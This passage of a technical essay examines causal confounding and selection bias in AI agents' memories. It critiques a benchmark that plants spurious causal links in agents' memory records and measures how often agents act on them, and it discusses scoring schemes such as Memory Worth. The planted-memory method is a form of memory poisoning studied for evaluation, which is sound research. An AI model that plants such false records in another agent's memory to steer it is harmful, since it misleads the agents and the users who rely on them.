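When a third variable is on record, it is tempting to adjust for it just in case. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four data sets of 100 points each to show the danger. In all four, the slope of the outcome on the exposure is 1, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with a third variable. Only the role of the third variable differs:

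| Role of the third variable | Slope after adjusting for it | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Collider | 0.55 | 1 |
| Mediator (a step between cause and effect) | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 directly |
| M-bias | 0.88 | 1 |

Adjustment cuts the slope roughly in half for both the confounder and the collider. Adjusting is correct only for the confounder, and neither the correlations nor a plot shows which variable is which.

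Time order is usually enough to tell the patterns apart. If analysts adjust only for variables measured before the exposure, they get the correct total effect in every case except M-bias. Trajectory logs make the order easy to check because every step is numbered. The task type comes before the search and the total step count comes after everything else, so the step count cannot confound the relationship between pickup place and success.

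M-bias involves two hidden causes. Suppose each record includes how long the previous run in the same kitchen took. That time depends on the agent's search habits and on how cluttered the kitchen is. The habits also determine whether the agent explores in a spiral now, and the clutter also affects whether it succeeds now. The earlier time is therefore a collider, even though it precedes both the spiral and the result. Adjusting for it makes the habits and the clutter correlated, and therefore the spiral and success too. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues cite arguments that pure M-bias is rare in practice, so adjusting for earlier variables remains a sensible default.

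### Randomising before or after a filter

With collider bias, the result of setting the cue at random depends on whether the filter acts before or after the randomisation. In the pickup-spot example, 200 of the 300 short runs cooled the tomato efficiently. Suppose a developer repeats those 300 runs, choosing the tomato's starting place by coin toss while each agent cools it as before. Efficient cooling then occurs in about 67% of runs from either place, so it is no longer correlated with the pickup place. If the developer instead randomises the place in fresh runs and the search again keeps only those under 8 steps, the correlation of −0.5 returns.

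A link that disappears after randomisation could have come from a hidden cause or from an earlier filter. Adding back the excluded records distinguishes the two. The repeated runs are also still an unusual sample, since only half of the 400 original runs cooled efficiently.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Selection Meets Intervention* that this difference in timing can mislead standard methods. In their example, blood sugar and hearing are unrelated but both affect the chance of Alzheimer's disease, and a trial enrols only people who have it. Doctors then lower some patients' blood sugar. Their hearing does not change, but the relation between blood sugar and hearing differs between treated and untreated patients, so a standard algorithm that compares the two groups concludes that hearing affects blood sugar. A treatment that lowers everyone's blood sugar by the same amount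 leaves the false link created by enrolment in place, because patients with higher blood sugar before treatment still have higher blood sugar after it. A treatment removes the link only if a patient's new blood sugar does not depend on the old value.

### What PC and FCI can recover

With more variables, independence tests can recover more of the graph. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and which takes its name from their first names. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, work through a graph with the same shape as the pickup-spot example:

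```
pickup place --> step count <-- efficient cooling
                     |
                     v
                 retrieved
```

Given data on all runs, retrieved or not, and some randomness at each stage, PC would proceed as follows:

1. It draws a line between every pair of variables, six lines in all.
2. It erases the line between any two variables that are independent. This removes the line between pickup place and cooling.
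3. It erases the line between two variables that are independent given a third one connected to either of them. Given the step count, neither pickup place nor cooling helps to predict retrieval, so two more lines go.
4. It repeats this with two conditioning variables, then three, until no larger set is available.
5. It looks for three variables in a row whose ends have no line between them. If the middle one was not needed to make the ends independent, it must be a collider. Pickup place and cooling therefore both get arrows into the step count.
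6. It directs the remaining lines wherever the opposite direction would create another collider or a cycle. The last line becomes an arrow from the step count to retrieval.

Here PC finds the whole graph. For a fork or a chain on its own, it would leave the lines without arrows.

PC assumes that no two variables have an unrecorded common cause, and *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) includes the absence of selection bias in the same assumption. If the data consist only of retrieved runs, pickup place and cooling are associated whether or not we condition on the step count. The lines between all three remaining variables then stay in place, and step 5 cannot be applied. The line between pickup place and cooling in PC's output would mean that one directly causes the other. Selection creates this whole association, though many researchers accept that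 selection can distort averages but assume it has little effect on associations, according to *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017).

FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, drops the assumption about common causes. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) describes it as designed for any number of hidden causes and selection variables. It begins like PC, then tests additional conditioning sets that might separate variables linked through something hidden. Its output also has more kinds of line. Zhu and colleagues explain them as follows, leaving selection aside:

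| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B |
| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, and a hidden variable causes both |
| A o→ B | A causes B, or a hidden variable causes both |
| A o–o B | any of these, in either direction |

Given only the spiral and success, FCI would return the last mark, which shows only that the two are associated. It needs other variables to find the hidden cause. Suppose the records include a random seed that affects whether the agent spirals, and whether the target object was in plain view, which affects success. If spiralling caused success, the seed should be associated with success too. If success caused spiralling, the object's visibility should be associated with spiralling. When neither association is present, FCI puts an arrowhead at both ends, giving spiral ↔ success. *The Trap of Trajectory* reports such a mark for the spiral but does not name the variables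 behind it.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses a double-headed arrow for hidden selection as well as hidden causes. In its example, a car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works, and a mechanic sees only cars that failed to start. If such a car's starter works, its battery must be flat, so the two parts are linked among the mechanic's cars. A model with no selection, in which one hidden variable determines the state of both parts, gives the same distribution and correctly predicts how often charging the battery would make one of these cars start. The mechanic can repair these cars without knowing which model is true, but a developer choosing between a new storage rule and a better log needs to know.

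*Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) proves that selection can be distinguished from hidden confounding by observation alone in time-ordered data. The proof requires particular structural conditions, including the presence of suitable additional variables, so a pair of variables taken from a store of successes would not be enough.

### How the benchmark finds its pairs

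*The Trap of Trajectory* combines such searches with knowledge of each environment. Its procedure has four stages:

1. **Choose the variables.** For each step of a trajectory, these are the action, what the agent read from memory and its reasoning. For ALFWorld, the researchers add the kitchen, the task type and facts that the simulator tracks, such as where objects are and whether they are cool.
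2. **Build a causal graph** from these variables.
3. **Search for spurious pairs**, meaning two variables that are associated although no chain of arrows leads from one to the other.
4. **Classify each pair** by whether the graph contains a recorded common cause, points to a hidden one, or has a common effect that storage or retrieval selects on.

The paper describes the second stage in two ways. In the main text, the graph comes from the structure of the trajectories, but in the appendix, the researchers run the PC algorithm and use that structure as constraints. For ALFWorld, the constraints come from the simulator's rules, which list what each action requires and changes. For example, the rule for "cool" fixes an arrow from the command to the tomato's temperature before PC starts. Time order rules out arrows from later steps to earlier ones.

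Many of the important arrows therefore come from the rules, which is an advantage. In WebShop, the constraints rule out a direct arrow from brand to a successful purchase unless the buyer asked for a brand. The shop's scoring rules are better evidence for this than any test on 81 shopping runs could be. For ScienceWorld, the researchers also intervened directly by removing single actions from model solutions and checking what stopped working.

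Other constraints are less reliable. In ALFWorld, the constraints rule out a fact as a cause of an action in the same step unless it is a precondition of that action. But preconditions only determine whether a command works, and an agent may choose a command for other reasons. Walking to countertop 3 does not require a tomato to be there, though the tomato may be why the agent goes. In LoCoMo, the constraints add an arrow to each answer from every session that contains evidence for it, but a session where a fact can be found is not necessarily what caused that fact.

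If ALFWorld's hand-coded expert produced the 1,200 expert runs, two of the three variables for each step have no values, because that expert reads no memory and writes no reasoning.

The simulator's regularity also leads to errors in PC. The command "cool" always makes the tomato cool, so the command and the temperature carry the same information. Once either is known, the other adds nothing to a prediction of success, so PC removes both the line between command and success and the line between temperature and success. Cooling the tomato is still associated with success, but no chain of arrows connects them, so the real cause of success is classified as a spurious pair. Only a constraint that fixes the arrow from temperature to success would prevent this.

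The order of the checks in the fourth stage is a problem. In the paper's Algorithm 1, the check for a missing common cause appears to come before the check for a common effect. A typical collider pair has no common cause, so the algorithm would put it in the unmeasured class without checking for a collider. Checking for selection first would avoid this. The third stage also needs filtered records, because a collider pair is not associated in the full set and would not reach classification.

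The benchmark nevertheless contains about equal numbers of each type:

| Data set | Units analysed | Explicit | Unmeasured | Collider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,200 runs | 1,198 | 1,024 | 1,137 | 3,359 |
| ScienceWorld | 191 runs | 2,041 | 2,315 | 1,904 | 6,260 |
| LoCoMo | 272 sessions from 10 conversations | 621 | 538 | 649 | 1,808 |
| WebShop | 81 runs | 3,512 | 3,187 | 3,846 | 10,545 |
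| All | | 7,372 | 7,064 | 7,536 | 21,972 |

The smallest set, with only 81 runs, produced the most pairs, 10,545. Forming that many different pairs takes at least 146 variables, even if every possible pair is spurious. The total of 21,972 probably includes many repeats of similar pairs for different products or instructions, so it is not a reliable count of distinct false links.

In the test, the researchers plant the links in the agent's memory and leave the current task unchanged. Errors in the graph search therefore matter less for the test than for the labels of the three types and the claim that these links occur in ordinary trajectories. The researchers ask roughly 40% of the questions in the middle of a task and the rest at the end.

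### When a test finds no remaining link

The researchers put each candidate pair through two validations. The first tests whether the cue and the outcome are associated, and whether the association disappears after conditioning on the confounder. For numerical variables they use the partial correlation r with Fisher's z-test:

z = √(n − k − 3) × arctanh(r)

Here n is the number of runs and k is the number of variables conditioned on. At the 5% level, the test detects a link if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For categorical variables, the researchers estimate the conditional mutual information, shuffle the data 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real data.

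A pair passes if the second test detects nothing. But a test can fail to detect a link because there is none or because there are too few runs, and the paper's rule treats both as proof that the confounder explains the entire association. Inverting the formula gives the range of remaining correlations that is compatible with each of the paper's four examples of explicit confounding, if each figure comes from the units in the table above and k is 1:

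| Data set | Correlation after conditioning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| LoCoMo | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
| WebShop | 0.09 | −0.13 to 0.30 |

The ALFWorld result is convincing on this point, but in WebShop a correlation of 0.30 between the rating and success could remain after conditioning on the brand. If the true correlation were 0.20, a test on 81 runs would miss it 57% of the time. The interval for LoCoMo is probably too narrow, because its 272 sessions come from ten conversations and are not independent.

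A fairer rule would set a limit in advance, say 0.1 in either direction, and accept a pair only if the whole interval lies within it. Of these four examples, only the ALFWorld one would pass.

The researchers also correct for the large number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, set at 5%. When someone tests thousands of pairs, many will appear associated by chance, and the procedure limits the expected share of these false links among those reported. This is useful in the first half of the validation. If the researchers also apply it in the second half, it makes the check less strict, because it raises the evidence needed to say that a link remains, so more pairs pass as fully explained.

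With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, because the original data counts as one of the arrangements. The procedure can then detect remaining links only if at least 2% of all the pairs tested have them. If only 1% did, it would detect none, and all of those pairs would pass.

Missed links also cause errors earlier, when PC builds the graph. Averin and colleagues explain that a false detection adds an extra line, whereas a missed link removes a real one and can also send other arrows in the wrong direction. Tests lose power as the conditioning set grows, and limiting the share of false detections does not guarantee a correct graph. More flexible tests do not fully solve these problems. Averin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous data, any conditional independence test that keeps its false-alarm rate low for every possible distribution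 has no power to detect any link. Every useful test therefore has to assume something about the data.

### Edited and replayed trajectories

In the second validation, the researchers change the trajectories to make one set in which the confounder is fixed and another in which it varies. They count a link as spurious if it appears only when the confounder varies. They fix the confounder at its most common value, so they would miss a link that exists only at other values.

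In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, they replay trajectories with the chosen variable held constant. Suppose they set the task to cooling and replay the commands from all 1,200 runs. The runs recorded in cooling tasks succeed, and nearly all the others fail because their commands never cool anything. If the cooling runs are also the ones that visit the fridge first, the correlation between fridge visits and success is close to 1 in the replays, although every replay has the same task type. This happens because the original task type still determines the commands, which determine both the fridge visits and the result. To remove that influence, the agent would have to choose its commands again, as in the spiral example. Luo and colleagues handle a similar problem by drawing two copies of the affected variables, one for the world before the intervention and one for after.

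For LoCoMo and WebShop there is no simulator to replay, so a language model rewrites the relevant passage and leaves the rest alone. The changes outside that passage must stay below 15% of the text, and a second model checks the result for contradictions. The researchers allow up to three more attempts if an edit fails. (The appendix also states that no language model takes part in either validation, which contradicts this.)

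Rewriting one passage of a record does not change the rest of it. If the model changes every product's brand to the most common one but leaves the ratings and purchases alone, the correlation between rating and success stays at 0.51. By the paper's rule, a link that persists with the confounder fixed is not spurious, so the pair should be dropped. The correlation can fall only if the model also rewrites ratings or results, and then it depends on the model's assumptions about shopping. Since 3,512 explicit pairs from WebShop passed, "holding fixed" may have meant comparing existing runs with the same brand. That would repeat the first validation and would not be an independent check.

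The pickup-spot example has a similar ambiguity, because the paper reports that the link disappears when the step count is "held fixed", which could mean intervening on the count or conditioning on it. Someone could intervene by overwriting the recorded step count with 6 in every record before the search. All 400 runs would then pass the filter regardless of pickup place or cooling, and the correlation between the two would be 0. Conditioning means comparing runs that happen to have the same step count, which strengthens the link.

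The paper describes a better test for collider pairs in general, which compares the stored records with a sample that also includes records the storage rule would have excluded. But a pair is supposed to enter the benchmark only if it passes both validations, and the first requires the link to vanish after conditioning on a confounder. Collider pairs have no confounder, and a hidden confounder is available only through a stand-in. Collider and hidden-confounder pairs make up 14,600 of the 21,972 pairs, and the paper does not explain how they passed the first validation.

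## How often do agents with memory act on these false links?

*The Trap of Trajectory* tests four memory systems on its four data sets. A-MEM and Mem0 search by text similarity. G-Memory and AriGraph also use a graph, which in AriGraph links short factual statements to the episodes they came from. The researchers pair each system with three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral Small 3.2, and run every combination six times. They also run each model without memory. These are the averages for Qwen3.6-27B on ALFWorld, in percent:

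| Memory | Accuracy | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| A-MEM | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Accuracy is the score on the original tasks, with nothing planted in memory. The last three columns show spurious reasoning ratios, which the researchers measure after planting false links of each type in the memory records. With AriGraph, the agent solves far more tasks than without memory, but its spurious reasoning ratios are three to eleven times as high.

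### What the ratio measures

The paper doesn't define the ratio's denominator. The most natural reading is that the ratio divides the number of spurious answers by the number of all test questions, but it could divide by only the number of questions for which the search returned a planted record. Suppose the search returns a planted record for 60 of 100 questions, and the agent gives the spurious answer to 40 of those 60 and to none of the rest. The ratio is 40% on the first reading and 67% on the second.

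About 60% of the questions come at the end of a trajectory, when the agent has nothing left to do. Many of these ask for a judgement, such as whether the task will succeed. Some earlier questions also ask for a forecast, while others concern a choice, such as whether to keep exploring in a spiral. The results combine all of these questions, so a ratio of 52.7% doesn't mean the agent took a wrong action 52.7% of the time.

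In nearly all of the paper's example questions, the spurious answer is "yes", so an agent that tends to agree would get a high ratio whatever its memory held. An agent that answered yes-or-no questions at random would score about 50%. Reversing half of the questions, for example by asking whether the task will fail, would expose a tendency to agree.

The baseline is also hard to interpret. The spiral question begins "Based on past memories", and an agent without memory has none, so "no" is the obvious answer. This may be why the ratio for unmeasured confounding is only 7.3% for the agent without memory. The rise from 7.3% to 77.4% combines the effect of the planted links with the effect of having any records at all. A better baseline would put the same questions to agents whose memories contain ordinary records.

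### Do more helpful memories mislead more?

The paper concludes that the benefit and the risk of memory come together, because a search that is good at finding relevant records is also good at finding spurious ones. The averages over all models and data sets fit this, since accuracy and the spurious ratio rise in the same order. A-MEM has 58% accuracy and a spurious ratio of 46%, Mem0 has 62% and 53%, G-Memory has 67% and 58%, and AriGraph has 68% and 65%.

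But accuracy and the ratio don't always rise together. In the ALFWorld results above, A-MEM gives higher accuracy than Mem0 and G-Memory, and lower ratios of every type. With Mistral, averaged over the four data sets, Mem0 has 67% accuracy and a ratio of 58%, while AriGraph has lower accuracy (61%) and a higher ratio (74%).

The gains in accuracy are not always clear either. On ScienceWorld, Llama scores 52.7% without memory and 56.4% with AriGraph, but the six AriGraph runs have a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

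### Is unmeasured confounding the main weakness?

According to the paper, unmeasured confounding gives the highest ratio in most results outside LoCoMo, because the hidden cause isn't in memory and the search has nothing to filter on. Outside LoCoMo, it has the highest ratio in 24 of the 36 combinations of memory system, model and data set. Across all 48 combinations, unmeasured confounding has the highest ratio in 28, collider bias in 14 and explicit confounding in 6.

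It also has the lowest ratio in 15 of the 48. On average, the ratio is 61% for unmeasured confounding, 53% for collider bias and 52% for explicit confounding. Which type comes out highest depends a good deal on the model and the data set (the numbers are how many of the four memory systems show that result):

| Data set | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3.6-27B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | unmeasured (4) | unmeasured (4) | collider (4) |
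| ScienceWorld | unmeasured (4) | collider (3), unmeasured (1) | unmeasured (4) |
| LoCoMo | explicit (4) | unmeasured (3), explicit (1) | collider (3), unmeasured (1) |
| WebShop | unmeasured (4) | collider (4) | unmeasured (3), explicit (1) |

On ALFWorld, Mistral's ratio is lowest for unmeasured confounding with all four memory systems. With A-MEM, for example, it is 36.9%, compared with 53.2% for explicit confounding and 58.6% for collider bias. The paper's explanation can't account for this, because the agent's tuning is missing from the records whichever model reads them.

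The wording of the questions could explain some of the pattern. Some answers that count as spurious, such as "yes, keep spiralling", are reasonable, and models may differ in how readily they go along with a pattern in their records. Some of the leads are also small. For Qwen with A-MEM on LoCoMo, unmeasured confounding leads explicit confounding by 0.4 percentage points (44.1% to 43.7%).

The paper adds that graph memories are especially prone to explicit confounding on LoCoMo, where repeated mentions strengthen the links in the graph. The two graph systems' ratios there are on average 14 points higher than those of the two similarity systems, only slightly more than the 12-point gap over all data sets and types. The gap on LoCoMo also varies widely by model, at 33 points for Mistral and less than 1 for Qwen.

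### The steps after one spurious retrieval

The researchers also tracked how often the agent decided correctly in the steps after it retrieved a planted record. Accuracy fell differently across memory systems and tasks, and sometimes partly recovered. They conclude that correcting the retrieval alone is not enough, because the stored record keeps influencing later retrievals.

A single retrieval could also cause lasting damage, which is a simpler explanation. If a record sends the agent to the wrong room, the agent is still there at the next step, and the wrong move stays in its context. Deleting the record right after its first retrieval would separate this explanation from repeated retrieval. If accuracy fell just as far, later retrievals would not be the reason.

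Selection can also distort such a curve. Attempts end sooner when the agent recovers quickly, so those still running ten steps later are mostly the ones going badly. Average accuracy could then fall with each step even if no agent was getting worse. The effect of the retrieval is the difference between this curve and the curve for the same tasks run with a clean memory.

### Errors that return in stored lessons

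Seeing whether errors last from one task to the next requires following an agent over many tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not trained on.

They compared memories that held trajectories, lessons that a model had drawn from trajectories, or both. In a fourth design, Anti-Persistence, the memory keeps only trajectories and outcomes. Before a task, the program either passes on the retrieved trajectories as they are or has the model draw a lesson from them, and it throws the lesson away afterwards. Their no-memory baseline was ReAct. Averaged over the nine pairs of model and data set, the final success rates were:

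| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with every kind of memory than with none. The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, fits only one comparison here, in which adding lessons to trajectories lowered success by about four points.

The clearest evidence against storing lessons comes from a version of Anti-Persistence that kept them for later tasks. Its success rate fell in all four settings. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, it fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% the model reached with no memory. The other three drops were between 3 and 12 percentage points.

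These drops could come from false lessons or simply from the added text, since lessons and trajectories share a limited context. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues favours the second explanation. They had GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson before it entered memory, then added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence on WebShop. Success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so unless the vetting was poor, even correct lessons can reduce success.

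Wrong advice did little harm in a direct test. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent succeeded in 23% with no advice, 40% with useful advice and 20% with advice that contained a wrong rule. With only 30 tasks, the difference between no advice and wrong advice is about one task.

Wang and colleagues also looked for errors being passed on. They flagged a lesson if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. Then they checked the lessons that models had drawn from trajectories made with a flagged lesson in context. In most of six settings, these "descendants" were themselves flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 points. This could be an inherited error, or it could be another fork:

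```
parent flagged <-- hard tasks --> descendant flagged
```

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could explain the pattern and make no causal claim. The flags are also noisy because a lesson needs only three retrievals to qualify. If agents succeed half the time, a harmless lesson with three retrievals has a 50% chance of being flagged.

### Can the models recognise a false link when asked?

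An agent might follow a false link because it doesn't understand confounding and selection, or because it doesn't think to check for them. Recent results suggest the second. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated systems from which they could request data, with or without an intervention. One set of 50 questions asked directly about probabilities and causal effects. Two models from the memory benchmark, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 98% and 88% of these correctly when they worked in separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation. However, they could run experiments, which an agent reading about spirals in its memory cannot do.

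Models also reason well about colliders that someone describes to them. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models short descriptions of two independent causes of one effect and asked for probabilities. When the effect was present, most models lowered their estimate of one cause when told that the other was also present. This is the correct adjustment, and the same one applies to pickup place and cooling among short runs. The models adjusted more strongly than the 48 students in an earlier experiment. Most also treated the two causes as independent when they were told nothing about the effect.

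Irrelevant text in the description weakened the adjustment in many models, though step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. This matters for memory because most of a retrieved record is usually irrelevant. The models could also identify the collider from the description, whereas an agent reading short runs has to infer that the search left out the long ones.

Older models found it much harder to spot the problem without hints. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on data sets with built-in traps, including confounding and the selection bias that Berkson described. The easiest version of a question named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest gave no hints. Over all the traps, the best model, o4-mini, scored 60.7% on the easiest version and 17.8% on the hardest. When it could write code to analyse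 the data, it scored 56.7% and 32.8%.

Models could also rely more on names than on data. Du and colleagues gave three models the same data on a drink, calling it "HealthPlus" in one version and "UltraSugar" in another. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" healthy and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed.

The questions in the memory benchmark are like the versions without hints. The fridge question, for example, doesn't mention the task type. If adding "consider what type of task this is" sharply lowered the ratio, the agents would seem to have the knowledge but not use it.

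Even the strongest current models often fail when they have to decide what to investigate. In ACED's repair tasks, the output of a system such as a greenhouse has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a fix. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol found a fix in 53% to 61% of cases where a confounded variable looked like the cause, and in 50% to 58% of cases where a filter had distorted the records.

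Some of these failures have causes other than trusting a false link. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. Models that answered direct causal questions well also did not always make good repairs, and vice versa. GPT-6 Astra had the best repair results but answered only 62% of the questions correctly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly but almost never produced a repair that passed all the checks.

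### From planted links to natural ones

How much harm false links do in ordinary use depends on three shares:

share of tasks harmed = (tasks in which the search returns a false link) × (share of those in which the agent follows it) × (share of those in which following it does harm)

The benchmark addresses only what agents do with false links once they retrieve them. Suppose agents follow half of the false links they retrieve, and a quarter of the links they follow do harm. Then false links would harm 0.25% of tasks if the search returned one in 2% of tasks, and 5% if it returned one in 40%. The benchmark's results are compatible with either figure, because the researchers set how often the search returns a false link when they plant the links.

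Even the second share may differ in ordinary use. Unlike the hand-picked records in the fridge example, a memory that an agent built up by itself would probably also contain failures that began at the fridge and successes that began elsewhere, and the agent might notice them.

The benchmark's count of validated pairs doesn't provide the missing share either, because it doesn't show how often an agent's search would return a record containing one. The closest figure to a natural rate comes from the software repair attempts that Xu, Li and Xu examined, where 16 of the 714 memory entries that agents acted on were harmful, though this includes harm of every kind. In household tasks, ExpeL's rule about the lit lamp shows that a false link can arise without anyone planting it, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

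## Can records of success show which memories help?

A developer can look for bad memories without planting any. An agent usually finds out whether each task succeeded, and the program knows which memories the search returned, so it can count how often tasks succeed when each memory is in the context. *When to Forget* turns this count into a score called Memory Worth:

Memory Worth = successes with the memory / (successes with the memory + failures with the memory)

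A memory that the search has never returned scores 0.5. The program keeps both counters rather than just the ratio, because 8 successes in 10 tasks are much weaker evidence than 80 in 100.

Other systems use versions of the same count. *Leto* (2026) starts each memory with a forecast of its usefulness and treats the forecast as a fixed number of earlier results, so one unlucky task changes the score less. *MemRL* (2026) gives each memory a value Q. As *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes the rule, every memory in the context gets the same update after a task:

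Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

Here r is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and α sets how quickly old results lose weight. Over many tasks, Q settles around the success rate minus the failure rate, which is Memory Worth rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Giving every memory the same credit for the outcome is crude. Xu and colleagues examined software repair attempts and found that 23.2% of those in which a memory helped still failed, while 5 of the 16 in which a memory did harm still succeeded.

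### What the ratio converges to

*When to Forget* proves that Memory Worth converges to P(success | the search returned the memory). The proof assumes that the probability of the search returning the memory never falls below some positive minimum, and that the success rate when it does doesn't change over time or depend on earlier results. Each result then differs from that rate by an error with mean zero, and these errors average out as tasks accumulate. The paper stresses that the limit is an association, so it can differ from the success rate the agent would have if the memory were in every context.

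The paper also assumes that, given the history, whether the search returns the memory is independent of whether the task succeeds. Taken literally, this would make the score useless, because every memory's success rate would equal the overall success rate. The convergence proof doesn't need this assumption. Interpreting the score as a memory's effect requires a different assumption, that the search doesn't favour the memory on tasks that would have gone better or worse anyway.

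Random retrieval meets that condition, and the paper's first simulation uses it. The simulation has 100 memories, each with a true usefulness between 0 and 1. Each task draws eight of them, and the chance of success is their average usefulness plus some noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness is 0.66 after 2,000 tasks and 0.89 after 10,000.

Sampling error accounts for the rest. Each memory is only one of eight, so a useless one scores near 0.44 and a perfect one near 0.56. After 10,000 tasks, each memory has appeared about 800 times, and its score has a random error of about 0.018. With that error, the expected correlation is about 0.88, compared with 0.65 after 2,000 tasks. More tasks would bring the correlation closer to 1.

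The narrow range of scores causes two problems. The paper suggests treating memories that score below 0.40 as low-value, but a completely useless memory would normally score higher than that. The narrow range also weakens another simulation, in which the search favours memories with high scores. The paper concludes that this feedback corrects itself, because the ranking stayed accurate, with a correlation of about 0.90. But with scores this close together, the selection rule (a softmax with temperature 3) picks the best memory only a few per cent more often than the worst, so there was hardly any feedback to correct.

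### Good memories that appear only in hard tasks

Suppose one record raises the success rate on hard cooling tasks from 20% to 40%, and the search returns it only for those tasks. Another record is useless, but the search returns it for easy tasks, which succeed 80% of the time anyway. Their Memory Worth is 0.4 and 0.8, so a program that deletes the lower-scoring record deletes the useful one. This is another fork:

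```
memory retrieved <-- task difficulty --> failure
```

The second simulation in *When to Forget* has 70 general memories of varying usefulness and 30 specialist memories, each with a usefulness of 0.85. Easy tasks have a base success rate of 78% and use only general memories. Hard tasks have a base success rate of 28% and use both kinds. Over all tasks, the correlation between Memory Worth and usefulness is −0.33, so the ranking is worse than a random one. Counting only hard tasks raises the correlation to +0.14.

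The low base rate of hard tasks can't explain the remaining gap to 0.89, although the paper attributes the gap to this rate diluting the specialists' scores. Once only hard tasks count, every memory has the same base rate, and adding the same constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change their order. Normalising the scores within hard tasks, as the paper proposes, would leave the ranking unchanged for the same reason. The 30 specialists are tied in true usefulness, but the tie lowers the highest possible correlation only to 0.99.

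More likely, usefulness had little effect on success in hard tasks, so the ranking was mostly due to chance. The paper gives no formula for that effect. If half of the 10,000 tasks were hard and used all 100 memories equally often, each memory appeared in about 400 of them. With an effect as strong as in the first simulation, the correlation would have been about 0.8. A correlation of 0.14 fits an effect about a tenth as strong. Running the simulation for longer would test this explanation, because the correlation should keep rising if it is right.

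Memory Worth also doesn't record what happens without the memory. Two more counters per task type, for tasks in which the search did not return the memory, would allow back-door adjustment. In the cooling example, 40% with the memory would then be compared with 20% without it, and the memory would look useful. But this adjustment requires a record of task difficulty or a good proxy for it. *When to Forget* suggests grouping similar queries or similar sequences of tool calls. If the groups still mix easy and hard tasks, some of the confounding will remain, as it did with the imperfect label for tuning.

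The same problem affects evidence that such scores work. *MemQ* (2026) also learns a value for each memory, and the value of the top-ranked memory had a correlation of 0.64 with success over 480 attempts. Useful memories would produce this correlation, but so would easy tasks that keep retrieving the same memories.

### A useless memory beside a useful one

A search by similarity often returns the same memories together. If one of them is useful, the others share the credit:

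```
useless memory retrieved <-- query --> useful memory retrieved --> success
```

*When to Forget* simulates two memories with usefulness 0.90 and 0.05. When the search always returns them together, both score about 0.49, and running more tasks will not separate them. When the useful memory appears alone in 10% of tasks, the scores are 0.496 and 0.490. The paper reports a meaningful difference only from about 30%.

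All of that difference comes from the useful memory. The useless memory never appears without the useful one, so its score should stay at 0.49 however often the useful one appears without it. When the useful memory always appears without the useless one, the paper reports scores of 0.546 for the useful memory and 0.000 for the useless one, and describes this order as correct. But the search then never returns the useless memory, so by the paper's definition its score should be 0.5. More tasks also won't raise the useful memory's score to the 0.90 predicted in the paper, because with seven average companions its limit is (0.90 + 7 × 0.5)/8 = 0.55, which it has practically reached.

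The log does contain evidence against the useless memory. Tasks with both memories succeed about 49% of the time, compared with 55% for tasks with only the useful one. Memory Worth does not include this comparison because it scores each memory separately.

The problem also appears with real text. The paper's last experiment uses 20 sentences and an ordinary embedding search, and counts a task as a success if the retrieved sentences contain the right keywords. A sentence on how to reverse a list in Python scored 0.77, the same as a sentence on general list methods that didn't help with reversing lists. Memory Worth did detect an outdated fact about Czechoslovakia, whose score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 after the questions changed. The score can therefore identify a memory that regularly accompanies failure, at least when the tasks are not unusually hard.

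### Memories that the search never returns

Some memories have no results to count. Behnam and Wang designed Causal Memory Policy to measure these as well. In their causal graph, the query affects storage, retrieval and the result, so it confounds any simple comparison. Because the store affects the result only through the search, the value of keeping a memory m for a query q is a product:

value of storing m = P(the search returns m | q) × (effect of having m in the context | q)

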